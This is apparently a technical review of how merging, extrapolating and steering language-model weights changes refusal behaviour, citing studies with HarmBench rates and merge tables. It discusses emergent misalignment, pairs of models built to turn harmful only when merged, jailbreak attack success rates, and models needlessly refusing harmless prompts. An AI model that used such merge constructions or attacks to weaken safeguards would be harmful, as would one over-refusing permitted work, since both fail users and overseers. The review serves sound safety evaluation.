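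Fine-tuning Llama-3 on reasoning or medical data increased harmful replies in all 11 HEx-PHI categories, with the largest increases in malware, fraud and political campaigning. Merging reduced them in most categories, but not all. If margins differ by subject, a single λ will restore refusal for some subjects before others.

### Adding alignment to a specialist model

Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, started with specialist models that had little or no safety training. Their method, MergeAlign, takes a base model θ, a specialist θ_d and a general chat model θ_a trained from the same base. It adds both task vectors to the base at full strength:

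θ + (θ_d − θ) + (θ_a − θ) = θ_d + θ_a − θ.

This is an extrapolation with coefficients of 1, 1 and −1, which sum to one. The merged model is the fourth corner of a parallelogram.

They applied it to medical and financial versions of Llama-3-8B, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the chat model. They measured safety as the share of safe replies to 659 adversarial "red team" prompts and to 3,021 prompts from the BeaverTails set.

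| Model | Domain score | Safe on red-team prompts | Safe on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 51.6 (medicine), 68.9 (finance) | 22.6% | 70.9% |
| Chat | 58.1 (medicine), 70.8 (finance) | 98.8% | 99.3% |
| Medical specialist | 61.4 | 29.7% | 67.8% |
| Medical merge | 61.3 | 98.3% | 99.7% |
| Financial specialist | 74.5 | 53.0% | 79.7% |
| Financial merge | 74.1 | 97.9% | 99.7% |

The merges were about as safe as the chat model and almost as good in their domains as the specialists. Some individual scores changed more than the averages. For example, the financial model's score fell from 74.4 to 67.6 on questions about financial reports but rose from 65.6 to 74.3 on judging the sentiment of financial news.

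Exactly affine logits would produce this result, even though the merge is an extrapolation. If the refusing token and its closest rival are the same in every model, the merged model's margin is the specialist's plus the chat model's minus the base model's. The medical specialist was about as unsafe as the base model, so those two margins probably nearly cancel. For example, if the specialist's margin is −4.5, the base model's is −4 and the chat model's is 5, the merged model's margin is 4.5. An equal average of the specialist and the chat model would have a margin of only 0.25.

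Experiments with SLERP, which interpolates between the specialist and the chat model without subtracting the base, fit this account. With coefficients that varied by layer, the merged model was safe on 92.3% of medical red-team prompts. With the same coefficients in every layer, the medical safety score was 88.5 when the chat model's weight was 0.7 and 79.4 when it was 0.3. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that SLERP did worse than MergeAlign because interpolating all the parameters causes more interference than interpolating task vectors. But MergeAlign also changes all the parameters, and an ordinary average is the same as adding both task vectors at half strength. The simpler explanation is that MergeAlign gives the chat model a coefficient of 1. Performance also suffered when Thakkar and colleagues reduced the strength of the two vectors.

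Thakkar and colleagues tested MergeAlign on two more specialist models, one for coding and one for mathematics, using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct as the chat model. The merge made the coding model safer with little loss of skill, but made the mathematics model less safe and worse at mathematics. They suspect that mathematical reasoning is especially sensitive to changes in the weights.

A second-order expansion around the base model shows where such a failure could come from. Write u and v for the two task vectors, f for one output, and H for its matrix of second derivatives at the base model. The constant terms, the slopes and each vector's own curvature all cancel, which leaves

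f(θ + u + v) − [f(θ + u) + f(θ + v) − f(θ)] ≈ uᵀHv.

The error depends only on how the two task vectors interact. If the two changes don't affect each other, it can be close to zero even when each vector is long and passes through strongly curved regions. The error is also proportional to the length of each vector, so it doubles if a specialist moves twice as far in the same direction. The mathematics vector may have been longer than the others or interacted more with the alignment vector, but Thakkar and colleagues did not measure this interaction.

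### Going past the safer model

If moving towards a better-aligned model helps, moving past it might help more. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, tested this with a method called ExPO. It takes a model before preference tuning, θ0, and the same model afterwards, θ1, and computes

θ2 = (1 + α)θ1 − αθ0.

The coefficients sum to one for any α. For example, they are 1.5 and −0.5 when α = 0.5. Ilharco and colleagues used a subtraction of the same form to reduce toxicity, but they moved away from a fine-tuned model instead of a starting one.

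Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to twelve openly available chat models with 1.8 to 70 billion weights. For each model, they used a reward model to score replies and chose α from values between 0.1 and 0.5. On a test in which GPT-4 compares replies, all twelve improved by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points after a correction for length. Other skills changed less predictably. On school mathematics problems, one Llama-3 model fell from 67.3% to 59.6%, while a Zephyr model rose from 11.4% to 27.3%.

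They also trained one model on different shares of the same preference data, and searched for the best α in each case:

| Share of data | Coefficients of θ1 and θ0 | Reward before | Reward after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 26, −25 | 3.13 | 4.79 |
| 10% | 9, −8 | 3.59 | 5.82 |
| 20% | 3.5, −2.5 | 4.37 | 6.08 |
| 40% | 1.5, −0.5 | 5.30 | 5.80 |
| 100% | 1.3, −0.3 | 5.66 | 5.81 |

According to the gap formula, coefficients as extreme as 26 and −25 could work if the endpoints are close enough together. The gap is proportional to the product of the coefficients, which is −650 in the first row and −0.39 in the last, and to the square of the distance between the endpoints. With equal curvature, the two gaps would be the same size if the endpoints in the first row were about 41 times closer together than those in the last. A model trained on a twentieth of the data takes far fewer steps, so it may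 well have moved much less.

Extrapolation amplifies everything that training changed, including unwanted habits. In the training data, preferred replies averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated the model trained on 40% of the data, even a very small α made its replies much longer, without a lasting gain in reward. They suspect that the model had partly learned to write longer replies instead of better ones.

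The same could happen with refusal. Suppose safety training raises the margin on a harmful prompt from 1 to 3, and on a harmless but similar-sounding prompt from −4 to −1. With affine logits and coefficients of 1.5 and −0.5, the margins become 4 and 0.5. The model now refuses the harmful prompt more firmly, but also refuses the harmless one. ExPO's tests measured general preference, so they don't show whether this happened. Zheng and colleagues say that real deployments need additional safety training.

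Weight steering tries to isolate the wanted change. A developer fine-tunes one copy of a model to show a behaviour and another to show its opposite, then adds the difference between them to the model:

θ + k(θ₊ − θ₋).

The coefficients are 1, k and −k, so they also sum to one. If both copies learn to write longer replies, that change tends to cancel in the subtraction. With affine logits, steering would add k times the difference between the copies' margins. For example, if the copies have margins of 4 and −2 and k is 0.5, steering would add 3. This prediction fails outside the range where the logits are nearly affine, as it does for any other extrapolation.

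The result depends on the choice of the two models as well as on the coefficients. Zheng and colleagues found that extrapolating from a base model past its instruction-tuned version made replies worse. Extrapolation using two separately trained versions of a chat model gave no benefit, and using two models fine-tuned from different base models produced a model that collapsed.

Hu and colleagues saw a similar collapse when they extrapolated from Gemma-3-12B's base model through its instruct version.

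| Coefficients of instruct and base | Instruction following | Hard mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 77.1% | 55.8% |
| 1.1, −0.1 | 75.4% | 55.1% |
| 1.5, −0.5 | 58.8% | 33.9% |
| 2, −1 | 10.4% | 0.6% |

Of the coefficients Zheng and colleagues tried, 1.5 and −0.5 worked best for seven of their twelve models, but the same values did serious damage here. The line from a base model to an instruct model covers all the training after the base model, not just the preference tuning, so its endpoints are probably much further apart.

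Hu and colleagues did not measure safety beyond the instruct model. If logits are affine along the line, refusal would be stronger there, but an attack success rate would be hard to interpret once the output became gibberish, because a keyword detector would count most of it as successful attacks and a harmful-content classifier would probably count it as safe.

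## Experiments that average models with shared and unshared behaviour

Averaging two models' weights usually preserves most of a behaviour they share. If only one model has the behaviour, the average can lose nearly all of it by the midpoint between the two sets of weights. The closest test of the shared case used models that shared a harmful behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about refusal.

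### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a chat model on a narrow kind of harmful data can make it behave badly on subjects the data didn't cover, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts the original finding by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned chat models on code with security flaws. The models also began to give toxic answers to ordinary questions. Neither secure code nor flawed code presented as teaching material had this effect.

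Later researchers produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The resulting models misbehave only some of the time. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned three copies of a small Qwen model, one on each kind of advice. 27% to 35% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, meaning that another language model rated them coherent but scored them below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

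This makes emergent misalignment useful for studying merging. A model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and one fine-tuned on risky financial advice have learned different narrow behaviours, but both are broadly misaligned.

### Merging two misaligned models

Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, averaged such pairs. They used published LoRA adapters for two chat models, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and combined a misaligned adapter's update with a partner's:

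ΔW = (1 − λ)ΔW_misaligned + λΔW_partner.

The partner was either the other misaligned adapter or a benign one. Zhou and Rodolà rescaled the benign adapter's update to match the size of the misaligned adapter's update in each part of the network, so that values of λ would be roughly comparable across benign partners.

They then asked eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and measured how much of the misalignment the merge retained. For the misaligned pairs, 100% means that the merge's misalignment rate equalled the weighted average of its parents' rates. For merges with the benign partner, it means that the merge was as misaligned as the original adapter.

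| Partner's weight | Qwen, misaligned partner | Qwen, benign partner | Llama, misaligned partner | Llama, benign partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 78% | 92% | 77% |
| 0.2 | 91% | 62% | 86% | 45% |
| 0.25 | 84% | 51% | 86% | 30% |
| 0.3 | 83% | 37% | 88% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 96% | 10% | 83% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 1% | 92% | 1% |
| 0.6 | 96% | 0% | 91% | 0% |

The misaligned pairs kept 83% to 96% of the behaviour at every weight, while an equal mix with the benign adapter kept about 1%.

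The variation between 83% and 96% may be noise. Each figure is based on about 480 answers, and if a third of them were misaligned, the standard error would be about 6% of the rate. All 14 figures are below 100%, which suggests a small real loss. But the seven for each chat model share the same measurements of the parents, so an error in those measurements would shift all seven together.

Some benign partners had a much stronger effect without the rescaling. An adapter trained for retrieval removed the misalignment completely with a coefficient of only 0.1. Hu and colleagues saw a similar effect in the other direction. Giving Gemma's base model a coefficient of 0.1 removed most of the instruct model's advantage on a toxicity test. A model's coefficient is therefore a poor predictor of how much of its behaviour will appear in the average.

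### Is this just linearity?

Zhou and Rodolà also tested how much of the narrow behaviour survived. They rewrote the eight questions to fit the adapter's field, so that a doctor or a financial adviser asked about making a quick buck. As they added more of the benign adapter, the broad misalignment faded faster than the narrow. With Qwen's medical adapter and a partner weight of 0.4, the merge kept 37% of the narrow misalignment but only 10% of the broad. Across four misaligned adapters and seven weights, the broad behaviour faded significantly more in 22 of 28 comparisons and significantly less in none. A developer who merged a suspect adapter with a benign one and asked only general questions could find nothing wrong, even though the model still gave bad medical advice.

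They raise an obvious objection to their own work, that an average naturally keeps what its inputs share and weakens what only one of them has. They reply that this intuition doesn't predict two findings. The first is that the broad and narrow behaviours fade at different rates, even though averaging scales the whole misaligned update by a single factor.

The second comes from activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's internal state. When asked for a secret word that another model was hiding, an oracle trained on two tasks together was right 23.7% of the time. Oracles trained on only one of the tasks were right at most 9.5% of the time, and merges of the two single-task oracles were right 6.2% to 12.6% of the time. For the Qwen3-8B oracles, the best weighted combination of the two single-task updates captured only 37% of the squared length of the jointly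 trained update. The rest lay in directions that no weighted combination of the two could produce.

Both findings are compatible with exactly affine logits. A model's margin here is the logit of a misaligned answer minus that of an aligned one. Suppose the misaligned model has a margin of 4 on medical questions and 1 on general ones, and the benign model has −4 on both. With affine logits, the narrow misalignment ends when the benign model's weight in the average reaches 0.5, and the broad misalignment ends at 0.2. The two behaviours disappear at different weights because they started with different margins. The jointly trained oracle is in a different part of weight space from any merge of the other two models, so its outputs need not be an average of theirs, even in an exactly affine network.

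Affine logits could also explain the steep fall with a benign partner. Suppose each answer is a single choice between a misaligned and an aligned reply. The misaligned model gives the misaligned reply 30% of the time, and the benign model gives it 0.1% of the time. If the logits average exactly, the midpoint model gives it about 2% of the time, or 7% of the original rate. Averaging two models that each give it 30% of the time would keep the rate at 30%. This is a crude picture of an answer with hundreds of tokens, but it reproduces the main contrast in the table. Zhou and Rodolà measured answers, not logits, so we can't tell from their results how close to affine these models are.

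### Why the shared behaviour survives

The toy model with two refusal neurons showed that averaging two models can destroy a behaviour they share when they produce it through different internal mechanisms. Misaligned models, by contrast, seem to produce their shared behaviour through much the same mechanism.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) compared how three misaligned adapters change the internal state of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the chat models in Zhou and Rodolà's experiments. The adapters scored 0.90 on an index of how closely the changes align in direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters.

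The structure behind this seems to exist before fine-tuning. Nadaf compared the original chat model's internal state when prompts described the speaker as reckless with its state when they described the speaker as careful. Without any fine-tuning, pushing the model's state in the directions that separated the two made as many as 45.4% of its answers misaligned. Blocking those directions during harmful fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. If fine-tuning mostly strengthens something already in the chat model, separate training runs will tend to change the model in similar ways.

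Haseeb and Tahir found a similar overlap in their smaller models. Of 368 candidate attention heads (components that move information between tokens), three were among the five that contributed most to misalignment in all three models. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with that of the original chat model's heads. Misaligned answers fell from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one, so other parts of the network evidently contribute to misalignment too.

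One of Nadaf's results is weak evidence against Zhou and Rodolà's. Nadaf added together four adapters, each from a different field, and measured how much the merge raised the log probability of misaligned answers. The merge raised it less than three of the four adapters did individually, which Nadaf attributes to interference between the updates. But the merge still had about as much effect as a typical single adapter, and log probabilities can't rise above zero, so there was limited room for four effects to add up. The measure is also not very specific to misalignment, because training on harmless data from four fields raised it nearly as much as training on harmful data did.

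Small classifiers allow a cleaner test because researchers can control what each model learns. In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) fine-tuned copies of BERT, an early language model, to classify film reviews. They planted artificial rules in the training data, such as a special token that always appeared with one label. When two models had learned different rules, averaging them equally weakened both rules but preserved the shared skill of classifying reviews. When the two models also had a rule in common, the merged models kept it with a small drop in accuracy. An equal average of six models, each with its own rule, lost almost all of the rules.

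In one of their pairs, the models passed the same test using different rules. One model always followed the special tokens, while the other followed them only if a third token was present, so both gave the right label on reviews containing the third token. But accuracy on those reviews dropped partway along the line between the models, where the behaviour switched from one rule to the other. Two chat models that refuse the same prompts for different internal reasons could similarly have a point between them where refusal is less reliable.

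The training history of the models may also matter. Hess, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2025), in *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning*, trained image classifiers on pictures with a small coloured patch that revealed the class. When two models had separately learned to use the same patches, accuracy dipped slightly near the midpoint between them, but it did not dip when the second model had continued training from the first. This suggests that merging a model with one trained further from it, as Farn and colleagues did, is safer than merging two models trained separately from the same starting point.

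### Would shared refusal survive too?

Copies fine-tuned from one chat model inherit its refusals. Zhou and Rodolà's test was harder in this respect, because their chat models gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning, so each adapter had to learn the behaviour separately. If a behaviour that two models learned separately can survive averaging, an inherited one probably can too, as long as both fine-tuning runs leave it intact.

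Zhou and Rodolà's result is most informative about the riskier case, in which two teams separately train a pre-trained model to refuse. Misaligned models seem to converge because fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model, and the same could be true of refusal. *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?* (2026) reports that, before any chat training, a pre-trained Qwen model refused 97.5% of direct harmful requests, a LLaMA model 47.5% and a Ministral model 29.5%. But Zhou and Rodolà's misaligned adapters came from a single published family, and two teams with different data and training methods could end up with less in common.

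Refusal also has to meet a stricter standard. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests and a merge keeps 90% of that, the merge refuses about 89%, so the failure rate rises from 1% to 11%. Real refusal would probably hold up better than this, because a model that refuses almost everything usually favours refusal by a large margin, whereas a model that misbehaves a third of the time is closer to switching its behaviour on many questions.

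But similar test results don't prove that two models share a mechanism. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* that someone can deliberately build pairs of models that each refuse most harmful requests but comply with most of them once merged. Merges of ordinary pairs in the same study behaved much like their source models, giving harmful answers to between 1.9% and 24.0% of requests, compared with between 1.0% and 25.0% before merging.

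### One safety expert among five

Developers often merge models that don't share a safety behaviour. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned five experts from each of three Qwen 3.5 models, with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights. One expert learned safety, and the others learned mathematics, code, instruction following and multilingual tasks. Kozodoi and colleagues saved each expert at eight points in training, merged all five, and measured how often the merged model refused requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful prompts.

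The first figure in each cell of the table is the refusal rate when every expert had trained to its lowest validation loss. The second is the highest rate at any training length.

| Method | 0.8B | 2B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 7.0% / 8.5% | 12.5% / 12.5% | 25.5% / 25.5% |
| Greedy soup | 6.0% / 9.0% | 12.5% / 12.5% | 23.0% / 23.0% |
| Task arithmetic | 9.0% / 10.0% | 30.0% / 30.5% | 42.0% / 50.0% |
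| DARE with TIES | 19.0% / 23.5% | 37.5% / 45.5% | 53.5% / 61.5% |
| TIES | 20.0% / 24.0% | 36.0% / 36.0% | 53.5% / 68.5% |

Plain averages never refused more than 25.5% of the requests, while the best TIES merge refused 68.5%. The TIES figures are somewhat inflated because each is the best of eight results. But even at the lowest validation loss, TIES refused 28 percentage points more than plain averaging at 4B, using the same experts.

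We can't tell how much safety any of these merges lost, because Kozodoi and colleagues don't report refusal rates for the starting models or the safety expert. The nearest available figures are from *Do LLMs Know Their Vulnerable Scenarios?*, where a larger Qwen 3.5 model, with 9 billion weights, refused 97.5% of a different set of 200 requests before chat training and 100% after it. If the 4B starting model refused nearly as often on HarmBench, the plain average lost most of that model's refusals, but it lost none if the starting model refused only a quarter of the requests.

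The low rates could plausibly reflect a loss of safe behaviour, though. A plain average gives the safety expert a coefficient of only 0.2, and the other four experts may well have lost some of their refusals during harmless fine-tuning. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on school mathematics problems made two chat models substantially less safe, but less so than training on harmful data did.

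Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that TIES does better because safety training changes a limited set of weights, and TIES preserves those changes. The arithmetic supports this, because after trimming, TIES averages only the remaining updates that agree in sign. If only the safety expert's change to a weight remains, TIES keeps it at full size, whereas a plain average cuts it to a fifth.

But TIES may also have preserved refusals that the starting model already had, by removing some of the changes that weakened them. Zhou and Rodolà's experiments give some support to this second explanation. TIES was among the methods that most reduced a behaviour added by fine-tuning. With a partner weight of 0.1, a linear merge of Qwen's misaligned adapter kept 85% of the broad misalignment, while TIES kept 48%. The comparison is imperfect because the misaligned adapter had a coefficient of 0.9, so plain averaging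 barely diluted it. Measuring how often the Qwen 3.5 starting models refuse would help distinguish the two explanations.

The way Kozodoi and colleagues averaged the adapters could also have lowered the plain average's score. They combined the experts into a single adapter, but don't say whether they averaged the complete updates or the two factors of each adapter separately. Averaging the factors would have added cross terms and multiplied each expert's own update by 1/25 instead of 1/5. The low refusal rates would then be partly a result of this method, not of weight averaging in general.

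The low refusal rates were hard to predict from loss barriers. After five times the training that minimised validation loss, the average barrier between pairs of experts was still below 0.35, but the plain average of the 4B experts refused only 6% of harmful requests. Kozodoi and colleagues call the barrier moderate. If they used the usual loss per token, a rise of 0.35 lowers the typical probability of each correct token by about 30%, which is substantial. They also measured the barrier between pairs of experts but tested refusal on merges of all five.

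Kozodoi and colleagues point out that the greedy soup could also leave out the safety expert, because it chose experts by accuracy.

### One unsafe model among safe ones

*Model Merging and Safety Alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of merging models when some are much less safe than others. The test used general chat models (Llama 3 and Mistral) and specialists in biology (OpenBioLLM), science (MAmmoTH) and mathematics (WizardMath). A classifier judged whether each model's replies to 1,733 unsafe prompts were safe.

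Most of the methods tested were variants of TIES, DARE and SLERP, but one, LM-Cocktail, is a true weighted average. It sets the coefficients automatically, giving more weight to models with a lower loss on a few examples.

| Models averaged | Safe replies from each model | Safe replies from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, OpenBioLLM | 97.9%, 48.3% | 92.6% |
| Mistral, MAmmoTH | 91.5%, 64.8% | 72.5% |
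| Mistral, WizardMath, MAmmoTH | 91.6%, 80.0%, 65.0% | 62.3% |

The two pairs gave very different results, despite the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". The first average kept 89% of Llama 3's safety advantage over OpenBioLLM, although OpenBioLLM was the least safe model in the study. The second kept only 29% of Mistral's advantage over MAmmoTH. This fits the earlier point that no fixed share of a safe model is always enough. A specialist that complies with many prompts by small margins would be easier to outweigh than one that complies with fewer prompts by large margins. The coefficients may also have differed between the pairs.

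The average of three models was less safe than any of them. Zaman and colleagues had proposed, as a broad rule, that a merged model's score on any kind of knowledge lies between those of its worst and best parents. The average fell below that range by only 2.7 points, which is less than two standard errors if we treat the two sets of replies as independent. A TIES merge broke the rule much more clearly. After Hammoud and colleagues searched for the TIES settings that best preserved the models' skills, the merge gave safe replies to only 49.1% of the prompts, almost 16 points below MAmmoTH.

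They then added harmful questions, paired with refusals, to the examples that guided the search. The TIES merge of three models went from 49.1% to 76.6% safe replies, and its accuracy on two reasoning tests also rose. The same data raised LM-Cocktail's three averages by only 1.5 to 3 points, possibly because its formula keeps the coefficients fairly even unless the models' losses differ greatly. For example, two models with losses of 1.0 and 1.5 get coefficients of about 0.62 and 0.38. The safest merge of the three models, which used DARE with TIES and the added refusals, still gave safe replies to only 81.1% of the prompts, compared with 91.6% for Mistral alone.

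## How the choice of safety test changes the answer

The same chat model can look safe or unsafe depending on the test. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct replied unsafely to only 0.16% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a public test set. Ma and colleagues got harmful replies from the same model on 19.5% of the requests in HarmBench, and on 76% of a sample of those requests after disguising them to get past its refusals. Tests of merged models are just as sensitive to the prompts and the scoring.

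### 120 merges on one test

Ma and colleagues merged each of three chat models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B) with a copy they had fine-tuned on mathematics and, separately, with a public "uncensored" copy altered to stop it refusing. They used four methods (task arithmetic, linear averaging, TIES, and DARE with TIES) and five coefficients, which gave 120 merged models. They tested each model on 400 HarmBench requests and counted a reply as harmful only if two classifiers both labelled it harmful.

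Every merge used a single task vector, so task arithmetic with a coefficient of λ gives a point on the line between the two models, and λ = 1 is the specialist itself. The attack success rates for task arithmetic were:

| λ | Qwen, maths | Qwen, uncensored | Llama, maths | Llama, uncensored | Mistral, maths | Mistral, uncensored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original) | 19.5% | 19.5% | 17.0% | 17.0% | 48.3% | 48.3% |
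| 0.2 | 17.5% | 26.8% | 7.5% | 18.2% | 51.5% | 50.7% |
| 0.4 | 11.7% | 32.5% | 7.0% | 24.7% | 62.0% | 57.8% |
| 0.6 | 10.0% | 46.0% | 7.7% | 30.7% | 65.0% | 59.0% |
| 0.8 | 9.8% | 58.0% | 6.0% | 38.0% | 65.5% | 62.7% |
| 1 (specialist) | 10.7% | 60.3% | 7.5% | 53.0% | 65.2% | 65.2% |

Adding the mathematics model lowered the rates for Qwen and Llama, while adding the uncensored model raised them. On Mistral, which was much less safe to begin with, adding either model raised the rate by about the same amount.

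These results are fairly reassuring about averaging itself. No merge made by task arithmetic or linear averaging fell more than 1.5 points outside the range of its two endpoints, which is within the noise. With only one task vector, the two methods are the same formula, yet their measured rates differed by up to 2.6 points. Mistral's increase came from the fine-tuning, since the mathematics specialist was already at 65.2% before averaging.

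The choice of merging method hardly mattered either. For any given pair and coefficient, all four methods gave results within 3.5 points of each other. Kozodoi and colleagues, however, found that models merged with TIES refused far more often than models merged by plain averaging. This is because they merged five experts at once, so TIES had conflicts between task vectors to resolve, and there are no such conflicts with a single task vector.

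The apparent safety gain from mathematics training is mostly an artefact of the scoring. HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, and its official check compares the reply with the original work. Ma and colleagues instead used their two classifiers, which marked 21% of the copyright replies as harmful. The official check found no verbatim copying when they ran it on replies from the original models and the mathematics merges. They attribute most of the improvement to these copyright replies, so a developer shouldn't expect mathematics training to make a model safer.

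### The same merges under attack

Ma and colleagues then attacked some of the models, using a random sample of 50 of the 400 requests. The table shows results for two of the attacks. Each cell gives the rate for the original model, followed by the rate for its merge with a mathematics specialist at λ = 0.6. For Llama under attack 2, the second figure is a range over merges with several coefficients.

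| Model | Fixed requests | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20% / 10% | 48% / 28% | 76% / 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17% / 8% | 22% / 12% | not reported / 22–24% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8% / 14% | 20% / 10% | 54% / 70% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% / 2% | 0% / 4% | 64% / 60% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12% / 14% | 28% / 32% | 16% / 14% |

On the fixed requests, the mathematics merges of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama looked about equally safe. Under attack 2, Qwen's merges gave harmful replies to 66–76% of requests, and Llama's to 22–24%. Gemma was the safest model on fixed requests, but 60% of the attacks on its merge succeeded. Ma and colleagues suggest that fixed requests mainly test the opening tokens of a reply, where refusal is concentrated.

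Most of this weakness was there before merging. The original Qwen2.5-7B was already at 76% under attack 2, and the original Gemma at 64%. The largest rise after adding mathematics was on Qwen2.5-14B, from 54% to 70%, a difference of eight requests out of 50 that could be chance. Merging can still greatly reduce resistance to attack if the other model is unsafe enough. Adding the uncensored model to Phi-4-mini at the same coefficient raised its rate under attack 2 from 16% to 72%.

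The models also rank differently under the two attacks. Attack 1 almost never succeeded on Gemma but succeeded more often than attack 2 on Phi-4-mini. On Qwen2.5-7B's uncensored specialist, requests succeeded 66% of the time with no attack and 58% with attack 1. A low success rate for one attack is therefore weak evidence that a model resists others, and a developer who wants a cautious estimate should count a request as a safety failure if any version of it succeeds.

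With only 50 requests, each rate is imprecise. For example, Qwen2.5-7B's 28% under attack 1 has a 95% confidence interval of 17% to 42%. Comparing replies request by request gives firmer evidence. On that merge, attack 1 turned eight safe replies into harmful ones and no harmful replies into safe ones. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the probability of a result this one-sided would be 2 × (½)⁸, or 0.8%.

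Attack rates are also hard to compare when one procedure gets more tries than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that if each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 replies will be harmful. Extra tries don't explain Attack 2's high rate on the Qwen2.5-7B merge, however. Attack 2 makes several tries per request, but the most successful kind of try scored 74% by itself, against 70% for the whole procedure.

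### Refusal without recognition

A merged model can also keep refusing harmful requests but lose a finer safety skill. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two copies of the small chat model Gemma-3-1B, one to grade medical prompts on a four-level scale of harmfulness and the other to refuse jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests in disguise. They then merged the two with equal coefficients.

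| Model | Harm level correct | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Classification model | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Refusal model | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE with TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merges refused 81% to 85% of jailbreaks, nearly as many as the refusal model, but graded at most 12.9% of prompts correctly. Someone who measured only refusal would conclude that merging had preserved safety.

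Refusal survived averaging well even though the classification model refused almost nothing. The two task vectors were nearly at right angles (cosine similarity 0.011), so they didn't simply cancel. The refusal vector was also four to five times as long as the classification vector in every layer, so even after averaging halved it, it was at least twice as long as the full classification vector. If the logits are roughly affine, a longer update will tend to produce larger margins, and the refusal model's positive margins could outweigh the classification model's negative ones.

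Length doesn't explain everything, though. The refusal model was trained on about 262,000 examples and the classification model on about 9,000. When Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, its update had far fewer large changes. The linear average then refused only 58.8% of jailbreaks, but its classification accuracy was still only 10.5%. They tested only equal coefficients, and giving the classification model a larger one might have kept more of both skills.

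On the classification test, guessing among four equally common levels would be right 25% of the time, so a model that scores 0.6% is probably not giving a valid level at all. The original chat model scored 0.3%, though it can presumably recognise some harmful prompts. The merges lost the trained behaviour of grading prompts, but they may have kept some of the underlying ability to recognise harm.

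A merged model can keep refusing harmful prompts but start refusing harmless ones that sound similar, as in the earlier extrapolation example. Its refusal rate on harmful prompts stays the same, so the test has to include harmless prompts to show that the model no longer distinguishes between the two.

One measure of discrimination is the share of jailbreaks refused minus the share of harmless prompts refused. The difference was 61.8 points for the refusal model and 62.1 for the linear average, so linear averaging did not reduce discrimination by this measure. DARE with TIES would rank first among the merges on jailbreaks refused alone, but it also refused harmless prompts most often, and its difference was only 58.2 points.

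The pattern is similar across ordinary chat models. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit of 21 models, the rate of needless refusals had almost no correlation with the rate of unsafe replies (−0.03). One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts but replied unsafely to 11.7% of the toxic ones.

### Errors in scoring

Cohere's finding that automated judges recognise refusals better than harm also holds across many models. Al Hasan and Biswas had two language models judge the same replies. The two judges' estimates of needless refusal correlated at 0.99 across models and test sets, but their estimates of unsafe compliance correlated at only 0.36. The judges disagreed mostly about replies that gave indirect help or added a disclaimer, and a partly weakened refusal might look like one of these.

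Attacks make judging even harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on 6,442 replies with human-verified labels and found that, in typical attack experiments, they did only slightly better than chance on average. Ma and colleagues' two-classifier rule did better, agreeing with human labels on 84 of 100 replies. One of the two classifiers, Llama Guard, was much less reliable alone and gave attack success rates 10 to 40 points higher.

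Judge errors matter most for merging if they are more common on the merged model than on its endpoints. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = s × a + e × (1 − a),

where a is the true rate of harmful replies, s is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and e is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose an endpoint and an interpolant both have a true rate of 10%, and the judge catches 90% of harmful replies from each. If it wrongly flags 2% of the endpoint's safe replies but 10% of the interpolant's, because the interpolant writes less clearly, the measured rates are 10.8% and 18%. The merge looks considerably less safe when nothing has changed.

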